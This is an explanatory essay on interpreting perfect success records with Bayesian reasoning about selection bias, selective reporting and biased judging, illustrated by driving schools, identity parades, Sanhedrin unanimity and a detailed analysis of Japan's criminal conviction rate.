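# Perfect records: telling bias from selection in what is tested and reported

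## What a perfect record can and cannot tell you

A perfect record is a series of reported outcomes that are all, or nearly all, successes. Some courts convict almost every defendant, some journals print almost nothing but confirmed hypotheses, and some AI models pass nearly every safety test their makers set. Such a record may mean what it seems to mean. But it can look the same if somebody chose which cases to try or which results to publish, or if the judge applied a low standard. Statisticians study this problem as selection bias and selective reporting. Most of the reasoning uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and simple arithmetic.

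Suppose a driving school advertises 50 passes from 50 candidates. The school may be good, so that its pupils would pass any fair test at a high rate. This explanation is merit. The school may also have held back every pupil who looked likely to fail, which is case selection, the choice of which cases to test. Or it may have entered everyone and left the failures out of the advertisement, which is result selection, the choice of which outcomes to report after learning what they were. Finally, the local examiner may pass pupils who should fail. This is judging bias, which occurs when a judge, test or scoring rule returns success more often than the merits warrant.

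More than one of these can be true of the same school, and a small amount of each can together make a perfect record likely. Suppose the teaching is decent, and 80 percent of the pupils would pass if all of them took the test. The chance of 50 straight passes is then about 1 in 70,000. But suppose the 80 percent is an average over two halves of the school, one passing at 99 percent and the other at 61, and the school enters only the stronger half. The chance of 50 straight passes rises to about 60 percent. If the examiner also passes half the candidates who ought to fail, it rises to 78 percent. If the school would also leave a single failure out of its advertisement, the chance that it can advertise a perfect record is about 97 percent.

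The explanation matters because it determines what the pass rate measures. Under case selection, the rate is accurate only for the sort of pupil the school enters, so a nervous beginner learns little from it about his own chances. Holding back unready pupils is arguably part of an instructor's job, however, so case selection can partly reflect merit here. With a lenient examiner, the record mostly measures the examiner's leniency. Under result selection, it may measure only how many people the school put through the test. The most useful figure to ask for is therefore often the denominator, which is the total number of attempts, including unreported ones.

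### When nobody has selected anything

Even if the school entered everybody, the examiner was fair, and the advertisement leaves nothing out, a school with 50 passes out of 50 may have a true pass rate below 100 percent. A school with a true rate of 95 percent has a 0.95^50, or about 7.7 percent, chance of 50 straight passes. If a region has 200 such schools, about 15 of them will have perfect records through luck alone. The chance of a perfect record is about 61 percent for a school with a true rate of 99 percent, and about half a percent for one with a true rate of 90 percent.

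The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how bad the school could be. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is about −3, and for small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f, so f is about 3/n. For 50 trials, that is 6 percent (the exact calculation gives 5.8). Someone who reports this bound after every clean run, and only after clean runs, can claim 95 percent confidence in the sense that a higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. By the same rule, putting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

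In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the chance that the next trial succeeds, treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible at the start. After s successes in n trials, that chance is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how well each fits the data. It equals (s + 1)/(n + 2), a formula called the rule of succession. For 50 passes in a row, the average is the integral of p^51 from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p^50 over the same range, or 1/52 divided by 1/51. Candidate number 51 therefore has a 51/52 chance of passing, about 98 percent. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the record. Someone who knows that most driving schools have a 60 percent pass rate should not start by treating all rates as equally plausible, and will end up with a lower figure.

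Both rules make the strong assumption that the trials are independent and share a single success rate. If all 50 candidates drove the same quiet route on the same dry morning, their passes are closer to one observation than to fifty. With n = 1, the calculation behind the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is below 95 percent.

### Why the reporting rule belongs in the calculation

Bayes' rule compares explanations. The odds on one explanation against another after seeing the record equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is under the first explanation than under the second. The odds beforehand come from the prior, the probability one gives to each explanation in advance. If the school reported everything, 50 passes out of 50 is about 5,400 times more probable at a true pass rate of 95 percent than at 80 percent.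 Someone who began with even odds between those two rates should end up nearly certain of the higher one.

But the reader sees only an advertisement, and its probability depends on how the school decides what to advertise. Suppose the school keeps entering pupils until 50 have passed, then advertises only the passes. It will eventually advertise "50 passes" whether its true pass rate is 95, 80 or 10 percent, although at 10 percent it will need around 500 candidates. The probability of the evidence is 1 at every rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and the 50 reported passes give no information about skill.

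That result holds only if there were enough attempts. If the school had only 60 pupils, a true pass rate of 10 percent would almost never yield 50 passes, so 50 advertised passes would rule out that rate even if the school hid every failure. A school can also show a perfect record without hiding every failure. If its true rate is 60 percent and it hides 19 of every 20 failures, its next 50 reported results will all be passes about 19 percent of the time, which is more often than for a school with a true rate of 95 percent that reports everything.

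Discarding even one attempt per experiment can make a record look much better. Gregor Mendel's plant-breeding results match their predicted values so closely that their authenticity has been disputed since the early twentieth century. *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (2011) explores an explanation that doesn't require invented data. In the model, an experimenter repeats an experiment whenever its p-value (the probability of a fit at least that bad if the theory is right) falls below some threshold, and then reports only the better of the two results. With the threshold at 5 percent or higher, a misfit expected once in 20 experiments is reported only once in 400, because both attempts must come out that badly. This resembles a mild version of best-of-N, the practice of making N attempts and reporting only the highest score.

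The Monty Hall problem is the best-known small example of how a reporting rule affects what evidence shows. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. The columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the puzzle in 1990 and said the contestant should switch. She received thousands of letters, and many professional mathematicians told her she was wrong (Rosenthal, 2008, *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*). Her answer depends on how the host chooses which door to open. If he always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, he has a free choice when the prize is behind door 1, and so opens door 2 half the time, but he has to open door 2 when the prize is behind door 3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1 in favour of door 3.

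In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, compares that host with two others who show the contestant the same empty room. If the host opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hold the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already found the prize, switching always loses.

In 1977, the statisticians Philip Dawid and James Dickey defined the face-value likelihood as the probability of the reported data, calculated as though nobody had selected anything. They worked out in general how selection changes this likelihood and when it can be used unchanged. Some selection is harmless, as when a school advertises its first 50 results of the year, whatever they turn out to be, because the rule for choosing them has nothing to do with who passed.

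Statisticians still disagree about a related problem, in which the analyst uses the data to choose which question to ask. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) describes how frequentists, who judge a method by how often it errs over repeated samples, want the reported accuracy adjusted for that choice. Bayesians typically reply that once the data are in, the questions other data might have prompted don't matter. This view is close to the likelihood principle, which holds that only the probability of the observed data should count. The Bayesian reply works for an analyst who has seen the data, but the reader of an advertisement has seen only what the school chose to print, so the school's choice is part of his data.

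### Filtered evidence

Outside statistics, the same idea is called filtered evidence, which GreaterWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines as evidence that somebody selected because it supports, or opposes, a hypothesis. Yudkowsky's essay introduces it through a "clever arguer", a salesman hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He may say only true things, but he can leave out some of what he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. Each such fact is good evidence, but with enough signs to choose from, a salesman could convince a naive listener of anything using only true statements.

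*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* solves this problem by treating the speaker's statement as the evidence. A listener who is told that the fourth coin flip came up heads learns that a speaker following a particular rule said so, which is different from seeing the flip. In the essay's example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The listener has to work out how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

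In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Zack Davis (2019) calculates the odds that a coin is biased toward heads under two reporting rules. If the speaker reports flips 4, 6 and 9 whatever they show, each head doubles the odds, so three heads bring them to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds fall to 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

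Under another rule, closer to a typical perfect record, the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three to pick. That happens 99.7 percent of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70 percent of the time with a tails-biased one, so the probability that the coin is heads-biased rises only from 0.50 to 0.59. With a hundred flips to choose from, it would barely change.

Davis worries less about the filter than about listeners who misjudge it. A listener who knows the rule is never misled, but one who wrongly trusts the speaker to be impartial can end up believing nearly anything. His extreme case is a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. Ten thousand flips will include about 100 tails, enough for someone to make the coin seem to favor tails by reporting only those. Consulting several reporters helps if only one is biased, but it helps much less if they all filter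 in the same direction for the same reasons, even honest ones. If every driving school omits dropouts from its figures, comparing schools will not reveal the omission. Davis's partial remedy is disclosure, because readers who know how someone selected the evidence can correct for it.

A record can also be suspiciously short. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should start at 0.5 and climb with every point the salesman makes in favour of the box, because each one rules out the possibility that he had fewer. When he says "Therefore", it should drop sharply, because the listener now knows that he has run out. Similarly, if a school with 300 pupils advertises 50 passes, the low number suggests that it has no more to report. Psychologists call a related pattern the weak evidence effect: a weak argument for a claim makes people believe it less. Barnett, Griffiths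 and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, connect it to the way listeners allow for a speaker's hidden agenda.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against throwing out every favourable record on these grounds, since people can object that "somebody filtered it" to any evidence they dislike. The discount is for people who are hearing one side for the first time. Someone who already knows both sides of a dispute has no reason to infer further hidden facts from one side's speech, and the facts that side reports are still evidence. Courts try to avoid the problem by having two opposed parties, each with a motive to bring out what the other would leave unsaid.

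### When a longer run counts against itself

A longer clean run is often better evidence of merit than a short one, but a long enough run can instead be evidence that the test is broken. Suppose there is a 1 percent prior probability that the test passes everything, because it is rigged or broken, and that this school's candidates would pass a working test 95 percent of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the test is broken by 1/0.95, or only about 1.05. After 50 passes, the probability of a broken test has risen from 1 percent to about 12 percent. After 90 it is about one half, and after 180 it is 99 percent.

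How much a perfect record raises the probability of a broken test depends almost entirely on how often a working test would pass the same candidates. If it would pass them 99.9 percent of the time, 90 straight passes are expected, and they raise the probability of a broken test only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. So "nobody is that good" is an argument that the test is broken only if one has some independent idea of how good people are.

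The honest pass rate is usually uncertain, so a long run of passes can raise the probability of both a broken test and an excellent school. Suppose we initially assign a 1 percent probability to a broken test, 1 percent to an excellent school (with a 99.9 percent pass rate), and 98 percent to an ordinary good school (95 percent). After 90 straight passes, each explanation has a probability of roughly a third. After 500, the broken test has about 62 percent, the excellent school 38, and the ordinary school almost none. The additional 410 passes effectively rule out the ordinary school but do little to distinguish a broken test from an excellent school, which is the distinction that matters.

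A known-bad case can separate them with far fewer trials. This is a case that should fail, included deliberately to check whether the judge or test can return a failure. Suppose the examiner is sent a person who has never driven. If he fails her, the theory that he passes everyone is false, however long his record of passes. If he passes her, and a working examiner would pass such a driver one time in a hundred, her pass multiplies the odds that the test is broken by 100, about as much as 90 ordinary passes did in the first calculation.

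### Thirteen witnesses and twenty-three judges

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) treats this effect most fully. Its main example is the identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the perpetrator out of a line containing the suspect and several people whom the police do not suspect. The paper uses two figures from an experiment in which volunteers saw a simulated crime: 52 percent picked the perpetrator when he was in the line, and 80 percent picked somebody when he was absent. If those mistaken choices are spread evenly over a line of six, an innocent suspect has a 13.3 percent chance of being picked.

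They also assume a hidden failure, in which a small share of parades is biased, for instance because the suspect stands out or an officer steers the witness. In a biased parade, each witness has a 90 percent chance of picking the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is 50 percent. Putting these values into their formula gives the following probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect.

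| Unanimous witnesses | No biased parades | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 51.9% |

If one identity parade in a hundred is biased, confidence that the suspect is guilty peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. If one in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. This is because each witness at a fair parade picks a guilty suspect only about 52 percent of the time, so all ten would pick him only about once in 700 parades. At a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time. Each further witness who picks him therefore multiplies the odds that the parade is biased, rather than fair with a guilty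 suspect, by 0.90/0.52, or about 1.7.

Confidence falls back to 50 percent but no lower. A biased identity parade leaves the court with whatever it believed beforehand, so it isn't evidence of innocence. For the same reason, a driving school whose examiner is far too lenient may still be a good school.

The same paper gives an engineering example in which more testing stops helping. Cryptographic software often has to check that a large number is prime, and the usual test, Rabin–Miller, passes a non-prime at most one time in four. After 64 repetitions, the theoretical chance of error is at most 2^−128. But a memory error could flip a single bit in the program so that it accepts every number, and Gunn and colleagues put the chance of that at about 2.6 × 10^−13 over a month on an ordinary machine. By about the twenty-first repetition, a flipped bit is the likelier source of error, and further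 repetitions barely reduce the total risk. After 64, that risk is more than 2^80 times the theoretical figure. Error-correcting memory in the machine that runs the test removes most of the added risk.

Their third case is ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, the rabbinical court, tried ordinary capital cases before 23 judges. A conviction needed a majority of two, which meant at least 13 votes, but if all 23 voted to convict, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues model this with figures from research on juries (a judge votes to convict 75 percent of the guilty and 14 percent of the innocent) and an arbitrary assumption that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95 percent of the time. If 1 percent of trials are biased and the prior odds of guilt are even, the probability of guilt is about 59 percent after a unanimous vote, 79 percent with one dissenter and 95 percent with two.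 On those numbers the rule is sound and could even be slightly stricter, since a vote of 22 to 1 still leaves about a 21 percent chance that the defendant is innocent.

Gunn and colleagues credit the ancient jurists with surprising statistical intuition, but the Talmud gives a procedural reason for the rule. In the passage that Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana* reproduces, Rav Kahana states the rule, and the text explains that a capital court has to wait overnight before it convicts, so that some judge may think of a ground for acquittal. A bench that has already condemned the man unanimously will not find one. The statistical reading also appears within the tradition. *If They All Convicted Him — He Is Acquitted*, an answer by the rabbi Michael Abraham, says the accepted explanation is that unanimity raises a fear of bias, because among 23 judges one would expect at least one to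 see something in the defendant's favour. So the model gives a good reason for having the rule, but that doesn't show why anybody adopted it.

The result rests on assumed values for how often parades are biased and how often a biased parade picks out the suspect (90 percent). Gunn and colleagues suspect that their rates of bias of 1 percent and below are too optimistic. More importantly, the result depends on fair parades picking out guilty suspects less often than biased ones do. If fair parades did so 95 percent of the time and biased ones 90 percent, a long unanimous run would be evidence that the parade was fair, and confidence in the suspect's guilt would approach certainty.

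The bias also has to affect all the witnesses at once. Gunn and colleagues assume that it does, but note that real police might run the parade properly for some witnesses and badly for others. If each witness instead faced a separate 1 percent risk of a biased parade, ten unanimous picks would favour guilt by about 500,000 to 1. The independence assumption, which the rule of three also relies on, therefore determines whether ten unanimous witnesses are overwhelming evidence or scarcely better than a coin toss.

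The broken test must also be completely uninformative. In a simpler example about laboratory tests on a Roman pot, the paper shows that if a contaminated test keeps even a little power to discriminate, confidence falls as contamination becomes more likely, then rises again towards certainty as the weak evidence accumulates. If contamination is more common among British pots, so that 80 percent of contaminated pots are British, confidence in a British origin settles at 80 percent instead of 50. Real bias also varies in strength. Gunn and colleagues leave this out of their main analysis because the result depends heavily on how common each degree of bias is, and they lacked the data to estimate that.

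## Japan's criminal courts and their 99 percent conviction rate

Japan's district courts convicted 45,529 people in 2024 and acquitted 85, a conviction rate of 99.8 percent, according to the Ministry of Justice's annual White Paper on Crime. The rate was even higher, 99.95 percent, across all 203,801 criminal judgments that became final that year, of which 96 were acquittals. But more than three-quarters of those judgments were fines, and summary courts imposed nearly all of the fines from the case file, without a hearing.

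The district court figure also includes many uncontested cases. Japanese law has no guilty plea, so a defendant who admits the crime still goes to trial, and the court must find the charge proved. The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer and the economist Eric Rasmusen report in *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?* (2000) that defendants contested only 7.3 percent of district court cases in 1994. Courts acquitted in 45 of those 3,648 contested cases, a conviction rate of 98.8 percent. If defendants contested the same share of cases in 2024, and all of that year's 85 acquittals came from contested cases, the conviction rate in contested cases would be about 97.5 percent.

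Ramseyer and Rasmusen compare their 98.8 percent conviction rate for Japan with a rate of 30.9 percent for defendants who pleaded innocent in United States federal courts in 1995. However, most of the American defendants who weren't convicted had their cases dismissed. It is fairer to compare Japan's rate with the 77 percent conviction rate in the 4,765 federal cases that reached a trial verdict, though the gap is still large.

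Most suspects in Japan never reach court. In 2024 prosecutors charged 239,070 people and declined to charge 494,018, or about two in three. For ordinary crimes such as theft, assault and homicide, excluding traffic cases, they declined to charge 62 percent.

### Few prosecutors, strong cases

The case-selection explanation for the conviction rate starts with how few prosecutors Japan has. UNAFEI (2026), a United Nations crime-prevention institute in Tokyo, counts 1,889 public prosecutors in 2025, in a country of more than 120 million people. Ramseyer and Rasmusen estimated that in the mid-1990s each Japanese prosecutor faced about 700 arrests a year, excluding traffic offences, compared with 480 for an American state prosecutor. A prosecutor with that many cases will take the strongest first and may never get to the doubtful ones. Ramseyer and Rasmusen also estimated that American prosecutors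 brought roughly 75 percent of people arrested for murder to court, while Japanese prosecutors brought 43 percent.

More money could either raise or lower a prosecution service's conviction rate. A prosecutor can use it to take on weaker cases, which lowers his rate, or to work harder on the cases he already has, which raises it. Ramseyer and Rasmusen model this choice for a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He gains more from new cases when extra work on existing ones soon stops helping. They think this describes Japan, because a prosecutor there argues before professional judges and gains little from jury selection or courtroom performance once he has proved his facts.

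Later figures allow a rough test of whether prosecutors charge selectively mainly because they lack time. In the mid-1990s there were about 1,250 arrests per prosecutor, including traffic offences. Japan's Ministry of Justice reports that prosecutors received 785,317 suspects in 2025, or about 416 each. If lack of time were the main reason, prosecutors should since have charged weaker cases and lost more of them. The share of district court defendants acquitted doubled, from 0.09 percent in 1994 to 0.19 percent in 2024, but it is still tiny.

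A better explanation may be that prosecutors dislike losing. Every two years they move to a new post that depends on their performance, and many observers said that an acquittal leads to a worse one. This would make prosecutors cautious about bringing charges whatever their workload.

The number of uncharged suspects also overstates how many weak cases prosecutors screen out. Outside traffic cases, they declined to charge 156,264 people in 2024. In 68 percent of these cases they "suspended" prosecution, which means they thought they could prove the crime but chose not to prosecute because of the suspect's age, the gravity of the offence or what he had done since. Only 24 percent, about 38,000 people, were not charged for lack of evidence. Prosecutors charged about 106,000 in the same categories. Of the suspects they either charged or dropped for lack of evidence, they therefore dropped roughly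 one in four. They probably also doubted the evidence in some of the suspended cases, but there is no way to tell how many. Weak evidence was a more common reason for dropping murder cases, with inadequate suspicion the official reason in about two-thirds of those dropped in the mid-1990s.

### Judges with careers to protect

In the bias account, career incentives push judges to convict. Most Japanese judges join the bench straight from legal training and stay until they retire. The Secretariat, the Supreme Court's administrative office, moves them about every three years and controls how fast their pay rises. Judges generally want posts in Tokyo or another big city and consider small-town branch offices the worst posts. If the Secretariat dislikes acquittals, judges have a reason to convict, since an acquittal could lead to slower raises or a transfer that takes their children out of a good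 school.

The Secretariat had used postings as punishment before. In the 1960s many young judges joined the Young Jurists' League, a left-wing group. Under pressure from the conservative government, the Secretariat told them to leave it. Most did, but former members still received worse posts and slower raises for decades. The Secretariat also punished judges who ruled the armed forces unconstitutional.

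Both accounts can be true, and each affects the other. Prosecutors who expect judges to convict everyone have less reason to screen their cases carefully, so if judges are biased, prosecutors could charge carelessly without the conviction rate falling.

### A thousand suspects

Suppose police send a prosecutor 1,000 suspects, and he ranks them from the strongest evidence to the weakest and charges the first 350. A fair judge would convict nearly all of those charged but acquit a few of the lowest-ranked. A second judge convicts everyone who is charged.

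| Suspects | Fair judge convicts | Second judge convicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| 301–340 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 341–350 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All 350 | 99.1% | 100% |

The two judges' conviction rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though one of them does not weigh the evidence. The first 300 cases don't help tell the judges apart, because both convict in every one. In the last ten cases, the weakest that the prosecutor is still willing to charge, the rates differ by 20 points. These marginal cases make up under 3 percent of the total, so an average over all 350 almost completely hides the difference.

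Suppose the fair judge would convict 70 of the next 100 suspects on the prosecutor's list. If the prosecutor charged them too, the fair judge's conviction rate would fall to 92.7 percent, while the second judge's would stay at 100. Because the prosecutor doesn't charge them, the difference between the judges stays hidden.

Real bias is likely to be milder than convicting everybody, and then the rate may not move even when the bias does harm. Take a third judge, who leans toward the prosecution and treats each case as though it ranked 100 places higher. The prosecutor charges anyone who has at least an 80 percent chance of conviction. Before the fair judge, he stops at number 350. Before the leaning judge, he can carry on to number 450, where he wins 447 of 450 cases, or 99.3 percent. The conviction rate has risen by a fifth of a point, yet the leaning judge has convicted about 30 people whom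 the fair judge would have let go. (They need not be innocent. The evidence just isn't good enough.)

A 99 percent conviction rate is about what one would expect from careful prosecutors and fair judges, but also from prosecutors who have learned how much their judges will accept. Distinguishing between these explanations requires either examining the marginal cases or finding some evidence about what the judges want.

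### The careers of 321 judges

Ramseyer and Rasmusen examined the judges' incentives. They collected all 455 criminal opinions that district courts published in 1976 or 1979 and, after some exclusions, had a sample of 321 judges. A directory of judicial postings let them follow each judge's career for ten years before the opinion and ten years after. They measured the share of the decade that a judge spent in prestigious posts, such as chief judge or a Secretariat job, and the share he spent in branch offices.

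They then asked whether judges who acquitted did worse than judges who did not but had similar seniority, earlier postings and signs of ability and effort. Those signs included how often a judge had failed the entrance exam for legal training, whether he started in Tokyo and how many opinions he published. They also accounted for membership of the Young Jurists' League, using a roster that a right-wing group had printed in 1969 to attack the league.

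Judges who acquitted while sitting alone had worse careers afterward. An otherwise typical judge could expect to spend 23 percent of the next decade in branch offices, and 37 percent if he had acquitted alone, a difference of about 1.4 years. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Careers were not clearly worse among all judges who had joined in a published acquittal, whether alone or on a panel of three. But Japan's lower courts publish no dissents, so we can't tell how each judge on a panel voted.

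The asymmetry was clearer on appeal. When a higher court reversed a panel's acquittal, each judge on the panel could expect about two extra years in branch offices. When it reversed a conviction, the reversal did no measurable harm to the judge's career. The typical judge could expect to spend 22 percent of the decade in branch offices. A judge who acquitted while sitting alone could expect to spend 44 percent there even if the acquittal was upheld on appeal, and 59 percent if it was reversed.

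One possible innocent explanation is that the Secretariat was punishing judges for keeping hard cases they were supposed to pass to a panel. To check, Ramseyer and Rasmusen put solo acquittals and reversed acquittals into the same regression. Each still carried its own penalty, so breaking the routing rule could not account for all of the punishment.

Up to this point the study supports the bias account, but the two authors then read the cases. They listed the 18 judges who had acquitted alone and compared the time each spent in branch offices with the time their model predicted he would have spent there had he not acquitted. Eleven had spent more time there than predicted. Two of these had struck down a ban on door-to-door election canvassing, a law that helped the governing party and hurt the Communists, and one of them spent the entire decade in branch offices. Another judge had acquitted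 rioters who beat a policeman, on the ground that the police were making illegal arrests. Most of the rest had acquitted on points of law, such as the statute of limitations or the definition of mental capacity.

As Ramseyer and Rasmusen read the cases, none of the eleven had ruled that the defendant didn't do it. Two of the 18 judges had clearly acquitted on the facts, both in tax fraud cases, and neither spent any time in a branch office afterwards. The reversed acquittals were much the same, and several came from judges who had acquitted union activists for putting up posters on a company building. Ramseyer and Rasmusen concluded that the Secretariat punished left-wing rulings and poor legal reasoning, as it did in other areas of law, and that judges could safely acquit in routine cases. If they are right, the high conviction rate is due to the prosecutors.

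### How the conclusion changed

Ramseyer and Rasmusen had first reached a different conclusion. The abstract of their October 1998 draft, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1998), calls the shortage of prosecutors "not the full story", because judges face "seriously biased incentives". It adds that innocent suspects suffer twice, since prosecutors have less reason to screen cases for a court that isn't impartial. The May 1999 abstract, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1999), reverses this view, saying that the punishment "seems unrelated to any pro-conviction bias" and that low budgets are probably the explanation. The published version, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), keeps the later view but is a little more cautious, and they "suggest" case selection and low budgets as an explanation.

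The sample was the same 321 judges throughout, and the main penalties hardly changed. The authors changed their interpretation after looking at the grounds of acquittal. It is to their credit that they checked, and gave up a more striking finding as a result. But the published conclusion therefore depends less on the 321 careers than on a reading of the cases of 26 judges, those who had acquitted alone or had an acquittal reversed. The authors' data page for the 2001 article carries a version of the older abstract, which includes the claim about biased incentives, so someone who reads only that page will cite the article for a view the authors abandoned.

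### Two judges are not many

The claim that routine acquittals are safe for judges rests on very few cases. Two judges acquitted on the facts, and neither was punished. By the exact calculation behind the rule of three, that result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with the Secretariat punishing up to 78 percent of such judges. A third acquittal in a tax case, where the facts are unclear, also went unpunished, but counting it lowers the bound only to 63 percent. Company tax fraud also differs greatly from the case that worries people, in which police have arrested the wrong man for a murder and he has confessed.

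Some of the "legal" acquittals look partly factual, too. One judge acquitted a construction supervisor of manslaughter because the prosecution had not shown negligence. The judge spent 87 percent of the next decade in branch offices, against a predicted 40 percent. A panel of three judges excluded evidence from an unreliable confession and acquitted in part. Two of the judges did much worse than predicted, and the third did not. Ramseyer and Rasmusen treat the confession ruling as a legal matter because Japan's Supreme Court has long been sceptical of excluding evidence. But a judge who suspects that the police have the wrong man often has to start by disbelieving a confession.

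The sample of published opinions does not represent all cases. Acquittals made up 7 percent of the published opinions by single judges and 33 percent of those by panels, many times their share of all cases. Law reporters choose what to print, and lawyers are more interested in a new reading of a statute than in a judge's decision to disbelieve a witness. The published record may therefore include too few acquittals based on doubts about the evidence, which are the ones that matter here.

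Fear would make acquittals even rarer. A judge who expects to suffer for an acquittal convicts instead, and this method can't distinguish his case from the other convictions. The Secretariat doesn't have to intend this effect. A young judge who sees a colleague acquit a defendant and then move to a small town may not know that the reason for the move was a point about the statute of limitations.

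The study provides good evidence that judges lost their postings because of certain acquittals, at least partly for political reasons, but it only weakly supports the claim that ordinary acquittals did no harm to their careers. It also describes the 1970s and 1980s, when one party governed Japan without interruption.

### When citizens joined the bench

In May 2009 Japan added six citizens to the three professional judges who try the gravest crimes, such as murder and robbery causing death. A conviction needs a majority that includes at least one professional, so five citizens who have doubts can prevent one. The Secretariat has no power over the citizens' careers. If fear of a bad posting had kept acquittals rare, one would expect many more of them after the reform.

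That did not happen. In 2024 these mixed courts judged 848 defendants and acquitted 7, or 0.8 percent, according to the ministry's *令和７年版 犯罪白書* (2025), the Japanese edition of the White Paper. For murder they acquitted 2 of 192, while professional judges in 1994 had acquitted 2 of 589. The newer rate is three times as high, but the numbers are too small for this to mean much. At the 1994 rate, 192 trials would produce two or more acquittals about one time in seven.

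This counts against the theory that career fear alone explains the record. It would be stronger evidence if the cases had stayed the same, but they probably didn't. In 2024 prosecutors closed the cases of 999 homicide suspects, and the courts received 233 homicide defendants for trial with citizens, a ratio of about 23 percent. In the mid-1990s the ratio was 43 percent. The two ratios use slightly different definitions, and they don't show when the fall happened, so the reform may not have caused it. But a prosecutor facing a stricter or less predictable court has good reason to hold back his weaker cases. In the example of the thousand suspects, he would prosecute 250 instead of 350, and the conviction rate would stay near 99 percent. United States grand juries come closest to the opposite experiment, in which the cases change and the judges do not.

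The professional judges also deliberate with the citizens. Citizens who hear one or two weeks of evidence may well defer to three judges with decades of experience, regardless of the voting rule.

Japan has also brought some weaker cases to trial through its prosecution review commissions, panels of 11 citizens chosen by lot who can examine a decision not to charge. For decades the commissions could only make recommendations. Between 1949 and 1989 they held 77,000 hearings on 22 million such decisions. They recommended charges in about 7 percent of the hearings, and prosecutors changed their minds in about a fifth of those. Since 2009, a commission that votes twice for a charge can force a trial, in which court-appointed lawyers prosecute.

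Few such trials have taken place, and most have ended without a conviction. Courts acquitted the politician Ichiro Ozawa in 2012 and three former executives of the Fukushima nuclear plant's operator in 2019. These trials are about the closest Japan has to known-bad cases, and they show that its judges do not convict defendants automatically. They are a weaker test of whether judges defer to prosecutors, because the prosecution service had itself decided against charging these people, and a judge who acquitted them was agreeing with it.

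Appeals also reveal some doubtful cases. In 2024 the high courts turned 12 convictions into acquittals, a small number beside about 4,900 appeals, though many of those concerned only the sentence. The high courts also decided prosecutors' appeals against 20 acquittals that year, and prosecutors won convictions in four.

### Errors that reach the judge ready-made

Even a fair judge will convict an innocent person if the evidence against him is false but convincing. Much of what critics dislike about Japanese justice happens before a trial judge is involved.

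Police and prosecutors can hold an arrested suspect for up to 23 days before charging him, and they can question him throughout without a lawyer in the room. A judge has to approve most of that time. In 2024 prosecutors asked to detain 95 percent of the suspects arrested for non-traffic offences, and judges turned down 4.3 percent of the requests. After charge, 71 percent of district court defendants spent time in detention, and courts gave bail to about a third of those, up from one in eight in 2003. Defendants who deny the charge generally find bail harder to get, which is why critics call the system "hostage justice".

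Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that if Japanese defendants routinely confess, they must routinely get lighter sentences for it, much as Americans do in a plea bargain. That is plausible for the guilty, but detention gives guilty and innocent people alike a reason to confess. An innocent man who confesses in order to go home joins the nine in ten defendants who contest nothing, and even the fair judge in the example will almost certainly convict him. False confessions therefore raise the conviction rate even when judges are unbiased.

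Recordings of interrogations could expose some of this. The law has required them in certain cases since 2019, and prosecutors record many more by choice. They did so in 101,418 cases in fiscal 2023, up from 59,411 in fiscal 2015. In July 2025, a Justice Ministry panel called for recording in a wider range of cases, according to The Japan Times.

The best-known miscarriage of justice is the case of Iwao Hakamada, a former boxer whom police arrested in 1966 for the murder of a family of four. He confessed after about three weeks of interrogation and withdrew the confession at his trial. More than a year after the killings, five bloodstained garments turned up in a tank of miso at the factory where he worked. The court threw out 44 of his 45 written statements, accepted the remaining one and the clothes as evidence, and sentenced him to death in 1968. In September 2024, after a retrial, the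 Shizuoka District Court acquitted Hakamada, then 88, and found that investigators had fabricated evidence, including the clothes.

Most of the blame for Hakamada's conviction lies with the investigators, and the fabricated clothes could have misled a careful judge. But it is hard to blame bad evidence alone, because the judges knew that the police had obtained 44 confessions the court could not use, and still relied on the forty-fifth. One of the three judges, Norimichi Kumamoto, said in 2007 that he had thought Hakamada innocent and that his colleagues had outvoted him.

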